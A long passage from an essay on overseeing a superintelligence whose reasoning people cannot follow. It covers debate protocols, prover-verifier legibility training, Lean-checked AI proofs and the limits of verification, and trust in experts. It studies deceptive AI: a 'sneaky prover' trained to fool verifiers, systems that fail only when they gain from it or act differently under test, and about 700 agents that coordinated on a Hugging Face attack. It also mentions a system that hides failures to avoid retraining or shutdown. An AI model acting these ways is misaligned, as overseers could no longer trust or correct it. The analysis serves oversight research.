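Real debaters do not play perfectly, and in 2020 Christiano and Beth Barnes described a serious consequence, the problem of obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater might claim that a 600-digit number is prime, divide the possible factors into a thousand ranges, and claim that each range contains none. The honest debater can run a quick test showing that the number is not prime, but the test does not reveal the factors, and identifying the false step would require factoring the number. The honest debater could object that there must be an error somewhere, but a dishonest debater could say the same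 about a sound argument. The judge could run the quick test herself in this case, but most subjects have no such test.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed an answer in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One AI, the prover, breaks a claim into parts, and the other, the estimator, gives the probability that each part is true. The prover must then choose one estimate and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that part. The estimator no longer has to find the flaw. For example, if one range in a thousand contains a factor and neither side knows which, the estimator can fairly give each range a 99.9 per cent chance of containing none, and the prover cannot show that any of these estimates is wrong.

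Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater can win this kind of debate with about as much computing power as its opponent. The proof assumes that the argument is stable, meaning that very small changes in the probabilities do not alter the conclusion. The argument from a thousand ranges is unstable, because lowering each estimate from 100 to 99.9 per cent reverses its conclusion. A true claim may therefore fail if every argument for it is this unstable.

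### Experiments with judges

Most experiments on debate have used questions about a story that the debaters could read but the judge could not. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues used human debaters and found that judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 74 per cent after hearing one adviser who argued for the wrong answer half of the time. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 60 per cent without help to 88 per cent, and that of weaker models acting as judges from 48 to 76 per cent. An earlier study by Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debate did not help people who had little time.

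We can infer little about superintelligence from these results. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues point out in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) that the debaters knew more than the judges only because they had the story, and that they could support their answers with verified quotations from it. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind came closer in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), where some tasks gave the debaters no hidden information. On every task, debate worked better than a single adviser with a randomly assigned answer. But on tasks without hidden text, it did not consistently beat letting the weak judge answer alone.

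Yampolskiy's more basic objection is that an AI could tailor its lies to its listeners, so he finds it surprising that anyone would propose making people the targets of competing explanations. In a debate, though, an equally capable opponent has a reason to expose any manipulation. That helps only if the opponent can make the judge recognize the manipulation, and if exposing it wins more often than manipulating the judge more effectively.

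Some evidence supports his concern. Kirchner and colleagues trained a model to fool a smaller AI with incorrect solutions to maths problems. As training went on, people also became worse at spotting the errors, although the researchers warn that this part of their study had design flaws. The people saw one solution at a time, with no opponent to criticise it, so the result shows the danger that debate is meant to reduce but doesn't measure how well debate works.

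### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians have argued since the 1970s about whether to accept a result that nobody can follow in full. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map. They showed that every counterexample must contain at least one of well over a thousand arrangements of regions. A computer then spent more than a thousand hours checking that none of them could occur in a smallest counterexample. People could read the overall argument, but no one could work through the computer's part by hand.

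The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem changed what counts as a proof. Traditional proofs were surveyable, meaning that a mathematician could go through the whole proof and see that it was correct. Anyone who accepted the four-colour theorem, he argued, was relying partly on an experiment with a machine. Paul Teller replied that surveyability is how people recognise a proof, not part of what makes it one. On his view, the computer gave mathematicians a new way to check proofs without changing what a proof is.

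Yampolskiy cites unsurveyable proofs as examples of explanations that people cannot understand. The four-colour theorem supports this point but not premise 4, because mathematicians found ways to judge the result. In the 1990s, another team published a simpler proof that used 633 arrangements but still needed a computer. In 2005, Georges Gonthier announced that the program Coq had checked a complete formal version. Mathematicians are now more certain of the theorem than they were in 1976, but they still have no short argument that shows why four colours are enough.

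### Proof checkers and the Navier–Stokes problem

Coq and the newer Lean are proof assistants. Their users write each statement and proof in a programming language, and a small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. A user has to trust the kernel but not the person or AI that wrote the proof.

Checking results without understanding them has become important because AI systems now produce research-level mathematics. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) acknowledged that such proofs were hard to verify without expert review. In August, Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI had released solutions to ten long-standing problems with a complete Lean proof of each. The manuscript was 249 pages long, but noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that readers need only read twelve formal statements to know what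 Lean had verified.

In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the standard equations for fluid flow can break down. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians generally accepted the result because Lean had verified the formal proof, but learned very little from the 166-page manuscript. James Maynard of the University of Oxford said it was very difficult to extract any human understanding from it, and Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that it did not separate the important steps from the routine ones. The case shows that people can be confident in a result before they understand it. It is not yet an example of a proof that people are unable to understand, since Gómez-Serrano thought the manuscript could help the field after serious rewriting.

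The Lean proof also differed from the manuscript. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) use a simple example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* to show how this can happen. They gave a chatbot the true statement that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, along with a false proof that factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². That product is −1 when x is 0, whereas the original expression is 1. When they asked the chatbot to translate the argument into Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. A reader who knew only that Lean had accepted the translation might have trusted the false proof.

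In the Navier–Stokes manuscript, one estimate requires four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The corresponding Lean estimate requires five, so it is weaker. For another step, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen believes the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs.

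Lean checked the conclusion and one justification for it, but people were trying to learn from a different one. Similarly, an AI could present a decision with a verified proof and a readable explanation that nobody had verified, and an overseer might assume that the explanation had been verified too.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI released summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten groups, so for most results, readers have a proof but no account of how the model found it.

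About 42 per cent of the main results in OpenAI's AI mathematics manuscripts had a formal proof, according to a figure from the company's repository reported in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The article says that OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative who said that about half of the results had appeared without full verification.

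The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two relied on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others. The company says its own audit found the problems, while Infobae's report credits outside experts. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. He worries about the proofs without a Lean version and thinks some of them will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

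Even choosing what to check takes expert time, because Lean can confirm that a theorem is true but not that it is worth knowing. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean specialist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of the manuscripts on number theory. He thought seven were of interest, and only one of those he reviewed had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

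Mathematicians disagree about how readable the manuscripts are. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some as AI slop, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that those he looked at cited other researchers' work better. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found the solution to one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that he would have rejected it immediately as a journal editor. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics* reports a worry that mathematicians may be unable to build on results if they don't know how the model reached them.

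Michael Douglas of Harvard University said the release began a new era for mathematics. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a person who had proved the result related to the Riemann hypothesis would have won a Fields Medal, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. People had edited the manuscript on the Riemann zeta function to make it easier to read, which suggests that some of the difficulty elsewhere comes from poor writing rather than ideas beyond human understanding.

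Later in October, OpenAI said its model had solved part of another famous problem by proving that Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework used in physics, exists. Instead of releasing the 1,147-page proof, it asked five physicists to decide what to do with it. The committee wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before publishing it. Until it is published, other mathematicians can't check the proof or learn from it, and have to decide how far to trust OpenAI and the committee.

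### The cost of legibility

An overseer could refuse any decision that comes without a justification she can check. Yampolskiy objects that an AI allowed to make only explainable decisions would perform worse, and the same objection applies to this rule.

Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI used school maths problems to measure how rewarding a model only for correct answers affects the legibility of its solutions. They call a solution legible if people can follow it well enough to spot any mistakes, even if it does not show how the model really reasoned. As training went on, the model's solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

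The researchers then added a smaller model, the verifier, and trained the two in turns:

1. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The larger model, the prover, practised two roles. As a helpful prover, it earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. As a sneaky prover, it earned rewards for incorrect solutions that convinced the verifier.
3. The researchers trained a new verifier on solutions that included the latest tricks, and repeated the process.

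After training, the helpful prover solved many more problems than before, and people could judge its solutions about as well. But it solved fewer than the model trained only for correctness. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the scores at 60 and 80 per cent, so training for legibility reduced the number of correct answers by a quarter.

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that this estimate was too pessimistic, because the prover had to work out the answer and present it in the same text. Kim and Lee separated the two jobs. One model, the solver, learned to get the right answer, and a second, the translator, rewrote the solution so that a verifier could check it. If the solver was wrong, the training penalised the translator for making the mistake convincing. They used smaller models than Kirchner and colleagues had:

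| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained by a method like that of Kirchner and colleagues | 22.3% |

The translator removed almost all of the loss, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people found its solutions easier to check. They also note that the single model could not reason before writing its proof, which may have made its score unusually low.

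A translated solution only justifies the solver's answer. Kim and Lee call a translator faithful if it keeps that answer, even if the solver reached it by different steps from those in the translation. An examiner therefore could not rely on the translation to find out whether a lender had used an applicant's postcode.

These experiments also don't measure the loss that most concerns Yampolskiy, which is the loss of good decisions that have no checkable justification. Every school maths problem has a short justification, so the lost marks reflect how hard it was to train a model to write clearly. A chess program that had to justify every move with a forced win would give up many good moves, however clearly it wrote. Nobody has measured how many of a superintelligence's best decisions would be ruled out in the same way.

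The method may also depend on a moderate gap in ability between the prover and the verifier. It worked with verifiers that had between about one thousandth and one sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When the verifier had one ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions were hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out badly chosen settings as the cause, but they suspect that a verifier can be too weak for the task.

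### Limits of checking

Even a perfect checker confirms only the statement someone gives it. Lean's main mathematical library, for example, defines any number divided by zero as zero. Suppose a safety rule calculates a vehicle's speed as distance divided by time and requires the result to stay below 30. If a faulty sensor records a time of zero, the calculated speed is zero and the vehicle passes. The proof would be valid, and only a person who understood both the rule and the definition would notice the problem. The reader therefore still has to understand all twelve statements, though reading them is far easier than reading 249 pages.

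Many decisions have no formal statement to check. A regulator who approves a drug has to decide whether its benefits justify its risks for patients who differ from those in the trials, and no one has written that judgement as a theorem. A partial check may still help. Software can prove that, in a model of a power grid, a plan to disconnect part of the grid keeps every line within its limits. But engineers have to judge whether the model is accurate, and officials have to decide which districts should lose power.

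Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, claims that verification is limited even when the rule is exact. He treats a verifier as a fixed formal system that proves only true statements. Each case is a string x that contains the input, the AI's output and the policy it must follow. He shows that, for any large enough number n, the verifier cannot prove any statement of the form "x follows the policy and has Kolmogorov complexity above n".

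If the verifier could prove such a statement, a program could search through all its proofs, stop at the first one of this form and print x. The program would need a fixed number of bits plus enough to write down n, which takes only about 20 bits when n is a million. So x would have a short program, and the statement would be false.

The theorem prevents a fixed verifier from proving that a case x is complex, but not from proving that x follows the policy. It therefore does not support Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify every case that follows the policy once the cases are complex enough. Suppose the policy requires a car to keep at least 50 metres from the vehicle in front, and the input contains a million random digits along with a measured distance of 62 metres. The verifier can certify the case by comparing 62 with 50, however complex the rest of the input is.

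If no computation can decide whether a policy holds, a fixed verifier will miss some cases where it does. One such policy is that a program, run on a given input, will never send a message to an outside address. If a sound verifier could certify every program that obeys this policy, anyone could find out whether a program obeys it by running the program while searching for a certificate. Either the program would send a message or the search would succeed. Turing's work on the halting problem shows that no method can always give the answer, so some programs that obey the policy must lack a certificate.

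Hasan recommends that each decision carry its own proof. The verifier then does not have to find one, but it still cannot certify cases that have no proof in its formal system. A stronger system would certify more programs but would still miss others.

Oversight is still possible if a verifier sometimes rejects safe decisions, as long as rejecting them is safe. For example, an overseer can reject a new program and keep using the old one. But if the power-grid operator with ten minutes to decide gets no proof in time, rejecting the recommendation may cause the blackout that the recommendation was meant to prevent.

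## Trusting experts whose reasoning one cannot follow

An overseer who has no proof to check, or no time to check one, can still ask whether the source of a decision deserves her trust. Patients do this when they take a drug on the advice of a cardiologist whose reasons they cannot assess. Philosophers call such reliance on another's knowledge epistemic dependence. If it is reasonable to depend on a cardiologist in this way, it might also be reasonable to depend on a superintelligence. Premise 4 would then require more understanding than people have of the experts they already rely on.

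### Rational deference

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of its carburettor. He could collect the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. Instead, he has good reasons to believe that somebody else has good reasons for each one. His reasons concern the expert's training and research rather than lungs or carburettors.

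Hardwig holds that a layperson can rationally believe something on an expert's word even if the layperson has not done the research, could never learn to do it, cannot judge the expert's evidence and might not understand it. He argues that denying this has a paradoxical result. People would become less rational as their society learned more, because each of them could examine a smaller share of the evidence.

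Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics experiment whose report had 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent roughly 50 person-years collecting the data, and five regional groups then searched more than two million pictures for 47 events of the right type. Many of the authors would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in the paper, and none could have made the changes to physical theory that the result might require. Hardwig concludes that either people can know things without having the evidence, or a community can know something that no member of it knows.

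*Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* (Almassi, 2007) notes that Hardwig returned to the problem of missing evidence in 1991 and 1994. His 1991 paper, *The Role of Trust in Knowledge*, argues that scientists who refused to trust their colleagues could not obtain the best evidence in their own fields. It adds that this trust concerns character as well as skill, because a colleague must be honest and careful. *Believing on Trust* (Kappel, 2014) proposes an account of how such trust can produce knowledge.

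Hardwig makes a strong case that understanding is not necessary for rational belief. But oversight also requires the ability to judge a decision and correct it, and on this point his argument supports Yampolskiy. Hardwig says that a layperson may raise objections, but only experts can tell whether an objection is any good, so a rational layperson has to let them overrule her. An overseer who followed this advice with a superintelligence could judge whether the system deserved her deference, but she would never have grounds to reject its decision on the merits.

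### What a novice can find out

Hardwig calls the layperson's trust blind, or at least partly blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, objects that novices can often find evidence about experts without becoming experts themselves. He imagines a novice who has to choose between two experts who disagree, and considers five sources of evidence:

- the arguments that each expert gives
- agreement from other experts
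- credentials and other experts' assessments
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

The overseer of a superintelligence may have only one system to consult, and has to decide whether to accept its answer. She can still look for all five kinds of evidence, but each is less useful to her than to a patient choosing between two doctors.

### Winning the argument

Goldman accepts that a novice usually cannot judge an expert's argument directly, because much of it consists of claims that only experts can assess. A novice can still observe how two experts debate. If one expert rebuts every point the other makes, and the other never answers her points, that is some evidence that she knows more. Goldman puts much less weight on quick, smooth replies, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them without knowing more.

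Current AI systems are very good at persuading people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several AI models with human persuaders in almost 19,000 text conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the political issues and had paid time to prepare. On a 100-point scale of agreement, they moved their listeners 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and AI moved listeners 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In a separate test, AI raised the average charity donation from a £1 bonus by about 21 pence, while professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

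The AI models' advantage over the debaters seems to come from volume. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the models write at human speed and length, the number of checkable claims in their conversations fell from about 37 to about 12, and the models did no better than debaters who had practised against them.

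Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

Given these results, a convincing explanation is weak evidence of a sound one. Suppose a system's explanations convince an overseer 90 per cent of the time when its decision is sound and 80 per cent of the time when it is not. If she initially thought the decision had a 50 per cent chance of being sound, a convincing explanation should raise her estimate to only about 53 per cent.

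The listeners were paid volunteers talking to strangers about British politics, and a trained overseer with time and software might be harder to persuade. The effect of AI persuasion had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when listeners were contacted again five to ten months later, but that doesn't help an official who signs an approval on the day of the conversation. She could gain more by insisting on short answers and taking her time, since those conditions removed AI's advantage over the best debaters. They would not protect her from a system that was much more persuasive per sentence than any person, which these models apparently were not. A rival system that attacks each answer might also help, within the limits of AI debate.

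### Agreement among copies

Goldman shows that a second opinion, such as one from another doctor, can be worthless. He gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, but even a thousand followers who agree with him add no evidence that he is right.

He explains this with probabilities. Let H be a claim, and let X and Y be two experts who both accept it. The novice should ask how much more likely this agreement is if H is true than if H is false:

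P(X and Y accept H | H true) / P(X and Y accept H | H false) = [P(X accepts | H true) / P(X accepts | H false)] × [P(Y accepts | X accepts, H true) / P(Y accepts | X accepts, H false)]

The first bracket measures how much X's opinion is worth, and the second measures what Y's opinion adds to it. Y adds something only if Y would sometimes reject a false claim that X accepts.

Suppose X accepts 90 per cent of true claims and 10 per cent of false ones, so the first bracket is 9. Y has the same error rates. The value of Y's agreement then depends on how often Y repeats X's mistakes:

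| When X accepts a false claim, Y | Second bracket | Both brackets multiplied | Chance that H is true, from a starting point of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| accepts it 10% of the time (independent) | 9 | 81 | 98.8% |
| accepts it half of the time | 1.8 | 16.2 | 94.2% |
| always accepts it (a copy) | 1 | 9 | 90% |

The more judges there are, the more it matters whether their errors are independent. If ten independent judges each err 10 per cent of the time, all ten err together once in ten billion cases. Ten copies of one model with the same error rate may all err together in 10 per cent of cases, a billion times as often. An overseer who sees ten approvals cannot tell from the count alone whether the judges err independently.

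Even different models make errors that are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, and people would presumably choose many of the same ones. More worryingly for oversight, the overlap was larger between more accurate models, even those from different companies.

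*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors can weaken a vote. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. This comparison slightly favours the single model, because we know which model is best only after marking the answers. All 15 models were wrong on about 1 question in 60, whereas 15 independent models that each erred half of the time would all be wrong on only about 1 in 33,000.

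Asking one model the same question repeatedly is no better. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed experiments in which 53 students put difficult science questions to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and some smaller models, 50 times each. At least 80 per cent of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77 per cent of cases, but the majority answer was wrong in 48 per cent of those cases. A smaller model in the same family gave consistent answers less often and was about as accurate. GPT-4.1 is now an old model and a better one would make fewer mistakes, but asking it the same question again would still not provide a second opinion.

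Human experts are not fully independent either. Goldman points out that people in one field often share teachers and influences. He thinks novices may still give some weight to agreement among scientists, because scientists criticise each other and often reach their views independently. Copies of a superintelligence would not reach their views independently, and they might also cooperate. In the Hugging Face attack, about 700 agents joined an operation that many of them recognised as outside their task, so their agreement was evidence of coordination rather than good judgement.

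### Credentials and interests

Patients can tell from a doctor's medical degree that other doctors examined her and found that she had mastered the accepted methods and facts. Goldman therefore treats credentials as another form of agreement among experts. Credentials depend on examiners who know the subject at least as well as the candidate.

People can examine a superintelligence on questions whose answers they know or can check. A perfect score would show that it had mastered human knowledge, but not that its conclusions beyond that knowledge were right. With human students, examiners can also infer knowledge they didn't test. A student who passes an anatomy exam has probably learned much that the exam left out, because people usually pass exams by studying more than the exam covers. Nobody knows how far the same inference holds for a machine, and IQ tests have the same problem.

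An expert's interests are often easier for a novice to discover. A patient can ask who paid for a drug study without understanding oncology. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 per cent of the studies paid for by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those paid for by drug companies.

An overseer can ask the same question about the company that sells an AI system. But the system may also have acquired aims in training that aren't listed in any contract or register of interests. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were apparently trying to satisfy an automatic check that, as far as METR knows, did not exist. Nobody could have guessed this from who built the agents and why. Interpretability research may eventually make such aims easier to detect, but so far it has worked best when researchers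 already knew roughly what to look for.

Goldman also warns that when a bias affects an entire field, the novice's other advisers will share it. If every leading developer trained its models to give answers that people approve of, all the models might learn to make bad news sound acceptable, and an overseer who compared their answers would find nothing wrong.

### A record without failures

Goldman thinks a track record may be the best evidence a novice can get. His example is a prediction that there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. In 2000, only an astronomer could assess this, but on the day anyone there will be able to check by looking up. Someone who keeps making such predictions correctly must know something, and a novice can establish this without learning astronomy. A novice can likewise judge a mechanic by whether the repairs work.

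Judging a superintelligence by its track record is the most promising way to trust it, because this does not require understanding its reasoning. If a system's true failure rate is p, the chance that it makes 1,000 decisions without a failure is (1 − p)^1000, which is about 5 per cent for p = 0.003. An overseer who sees such a record can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent. For failure-free records of other lengths, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of decisions.

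A limit of 0.3 per cent is low enough for film recommendations but not for a power grid. To show in the same way that the failure rate is below one in a million, people would need to observe about three million decisions without a failure. They would have to let the system make those decisions before they had this evidence, or simulate them realistically.

The calculation also holds only if future cases resemble past ones and the system behaves the same way when the stakes change. A system might be perfectly reliable except when a failure would bring it some large advantage, and always fail then. If such cases make up 1 in 10,000 decisions, it has about a 90 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 decisions without a failure, and its record will then look exactly like that of a trustworthy system. If the overseer knows which decisions are dangerous, she can count them separately, but she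 will have few of them. Ten dangerous decisions without a failure show, with the same confidence, only that the failure rate in such cases is below 26 per cent.

A third assumption is that people notice failures. Anyone can check whether a predicted eclipse happens, but if a system rejects a drug that would have worked, no patient will take it and people may never discover the mistake. If people notice only half of a system's failures, the limit after 1,000 decisions rises from 0.3 to 0.6 per cent, and they may not know that they are missing half.

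A surgeon's record has the same statistical weaknesses, but patients can rely on it more because they also know that few surgeons begin to harm people after 1,000 operations and that she would gain nothing from it, so she probably won't. Goldman adds that experts with good records can train others, and a novice may then infer that those trainees are competent too. It is much less clear that a new version of an AI model will be as reliable as the previous one, because its developer may have changed both its training and its size.

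### Reliability without reasons

Computer simulations raised this problem before modern AI did. Engineers use simulations that perform far more steps than anyone could check by hand. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defended this practice in *Grounds for Trust* (2018) with a view they called computational reliabilism. On their account, people may justifiably believe a simulation's result without being able to follow the process behind it, if that process is reliable, meaning that it gives correct results most of the time. Evidence of reliability comes from tests of the program and of its fit with reality, checks that different models give similar results, the history of successes and failures with similar methods, and expert knowledge.

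Engineers can have good reason to trust a simulation of wind blowing against a bridge without following every step of the calculation. They can test the program on simple cases with known answers, compare its results with those from a model in a wind tunnel, and rerun it using different assumptions. They also understand the equations of air flow it solves, which gives them a reason to expect that it will work for a bridge nobody has built yet.

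Most of the support that computational reliabilism offers for trusting a simulation is weaker for a superintelligence. Its developers know the training procedure but have no established theory of what the trained network computes, so they have less reason to expect good results in unfamiliar cases. Agreement between models may reflect shared errors. An AI system might also behave better while it is being tested, which a simulation of a bridge does not do. Computational reliabilism therefore identifies the evidence an overseer needs but does not show that she can get it.

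Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system can be an epistemic authority, a source that people ought to defer to because it is in a better position to know. Andrea Ferrario, Alessandro Facchini and Alberto Termine (2024) argue that it cannot, because expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack. In *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025), Rico Hauswald accepts that AI systems do not share their beliefs with laypeople as human experts do, but thinks they can still meet many of the demands people make of an authority.

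For oversight, whether an AI system understands its subject matters less than how much weight to give its answers. Sailors were right to rely on barometers, which understand nothing. In *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), Benjamin Lange discusses pre-emption, the view that an authority's answer should replace one's own reasons on a question. He argues that AI systems make the known dangers of this view worse because they are opaque and often give no sign when they fail. He prefers that people treat AI answers as strong evidence and weigh them with everything else they know.

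Suppose an AI system recommends ten times the usual dose of a drug. Under pre-emption, a pharmacist who regards the system as an authority would disregard her alarm. On Lange's view, her alarm still counts, and she would at least ask for confirmation. Lange's view is better for oversight, but it helps less as the system improves. If the system were right in 9,999 out of 10,000 disagreements with pharmacists, her alarm would almost always be mistaken, and she would need some other sign to identify the one case in which it was justified.

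### The missing peers

Hardwig says a layperson has to worry about an expert's bias or dishonesty far more than the expert's colleagues do, because the colleagues can test the argument. Biased colleagues, in his words, "will be found out". He also says a chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence. For example, a patient trusts her doctor, who trusts a cardiologist, who trusts the researchers who ran the trial.

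In human science, a chain of trust rarely ends with a single person. A physicist who co-wrote the paper on charmed particles expected another group to produce a better measurement within three years. No one understood the whole experiment, but for each part there were people elsewhere who could have spotted a mistake. Where such people are missing, experts do not simply defer. After Shinichi Mochizuki published a proof of a conjecture in number theory in 2012, most specialists declined for years to accept it because so few of them could follow it, even though he was a respected mathematician.

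The main difference between a human expert and a superintelligence is that some other people can follow the expert's reasoning. If a superintelligence's reasons really were beyond every human mind, people would ultimately have to trust the system itself. Everyone would be in the layperson's position, and nobody could tell the others which objections were good. Other superintelligent systems might be able to check its reasoning, but people would have to trust those too, on the same kinds of evidence.

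Human experts also live with the consequences of their work. An engineer drives over the bridges she designs, and a doctor who lies can lose her licence, reputation or freedom. The doctor also shares most of her patients' ordinary fears and loyalties. None of this automatically applies to an AI system. Developers can retrain or shut down a system that misleads people, but the threat deters only a system that acts to avoid being retrained or shut down, and such a system would also have a reason to hide its failures.

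The difference is smaller for decisions that people can partly follow. A system might be superhuman because it combines more studies than any doctor could read, but specialists could still check each study and how the system used it. Hardwig's argument then applies almost unchanged, because someone understands each part. It fails only for the decisions that premise 3 describes, and nobody has shown how common those would be.

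### People misreport their own reasons

Human experts often cannot explain their own decisions truthfully. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly all of them denied that it had any effect.

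Experiments on split-brain patients, whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain, are even more dramatic. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken's claw to the left half of one patient's brain and a snowy scene to the right half. He pointed to a picture of a shovel with his left hand, which the right half controls. The left half controlled his speech but had not seen the snow, and when asked about the shovel, he said that one needs it to clean out the chicken shed.

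In the Future of Life Institute interview, Yampolskiy himself says that people who try to explain their decisions usually give greatly simplified accounts. He offers this as support for his argument, but it also raises a difficulty for premise 4. If oversight required an accurate causal explanation, nobody could oversee a surgeon or a judge. In practice, people look at whether the stated reasons are good, whether colleagues agree and how earlier decisions turned out. These checks work even if the expert is wrong about why she made the decision.

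Human confabulation shows that trust in human experts depends heavily on checks other than their own explanations, and a superintelligence would weaken those checks. Human confabulation is no reason to believe an AI's account of itself, and chains of thought can also be unfaithful.

### Outside evaluators

Independent organisations that test AI systems could provide some of the scrutiny that normally comes from peers. Their income and reputation need not depend on a favourable result, which can reduce conflicts of interest. They can also keep their own records of failures, choose their own questions and compare systems from different companies. Hackenburg and several colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measured how persuasive models from four developers were and used software to fact-check the models' claims, without needing to understand how any model generated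 its text.

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how far such work had come by August 2026. The investigators could establish the agents' general motive but could not explain where it came from. They had six days and limited rights to quote, and they did not investigate the agents' training.

Companies or governments could ease some of these limits by giving evaluators more time, fuller access and the right to publish, which would make them much more like the critical colleagues on whom Hardwig relies. But if no human could follow a system's reasoning, evaluators would still be novices, though better-informed ones. They could study interests, records and behaviour under test, but they could not tell whether the system's justification for a strange decision was sound. AI assistants might help, provided they did not share the errors or aims of the system under investigation.

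The evaluators are therefore most useful while people can still understand the systems. They can learn now which tests predict later failures, and whether systems behave differently when they recognise a test. That knowledge would make a more capable system's track record better evidence of its reliability, even if nobody could follow its reasoning.

### Parents and children

Lucas Perry's comparison with parents, who can look after a child well without explaining all their reasons, suggests that this kind of trust may be good enough. Yampolskiy replied that it surrenders control and leaves open whether the system is doing what the person wants.

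Perry's example shows that such trust can turn out well, but not how to tell the good cases from the bad ones. A small child cannot tell them apart, and she does not choose or test her parents. She is usually safe because most parents love their children, and because grandparents, teachers, doctors and courts understand parents' reasons well enough to step in when something is wrong. The example therefore depends on parents having peers, which a superintelligence would lack.

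Yampolskiy is right that such a child is not in control, but his reply applies to fewer cases than he suggests. Adults can delegate individual decisions and still keep some control, including the power to end the arrangement. A patient under anaesthetic cannot direct the surgeon, but she chose the surgeon, agreed to the operation and can go elsewhere next time. Company directors who do not understand their chief engineer's calculations can still dismiss him.

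The power to dismiss a system is useful only if people know when to use it and the system cannot stop them. Directors who cannot follow their engineers' calculations learn that something is wrong from accidents, complaints and the opinions of other engineers. An overseer of a superintelligence would also learn from accidents and complaints, though these come late, and perhaps from evaluators. She could limit the damage by delegating only decisions she can reverse and by extending the system's authority slowly as its record grows. Dismissing the system later would help very little if its decision could not be undone, such as a decision to release an engineered organism into the wild.
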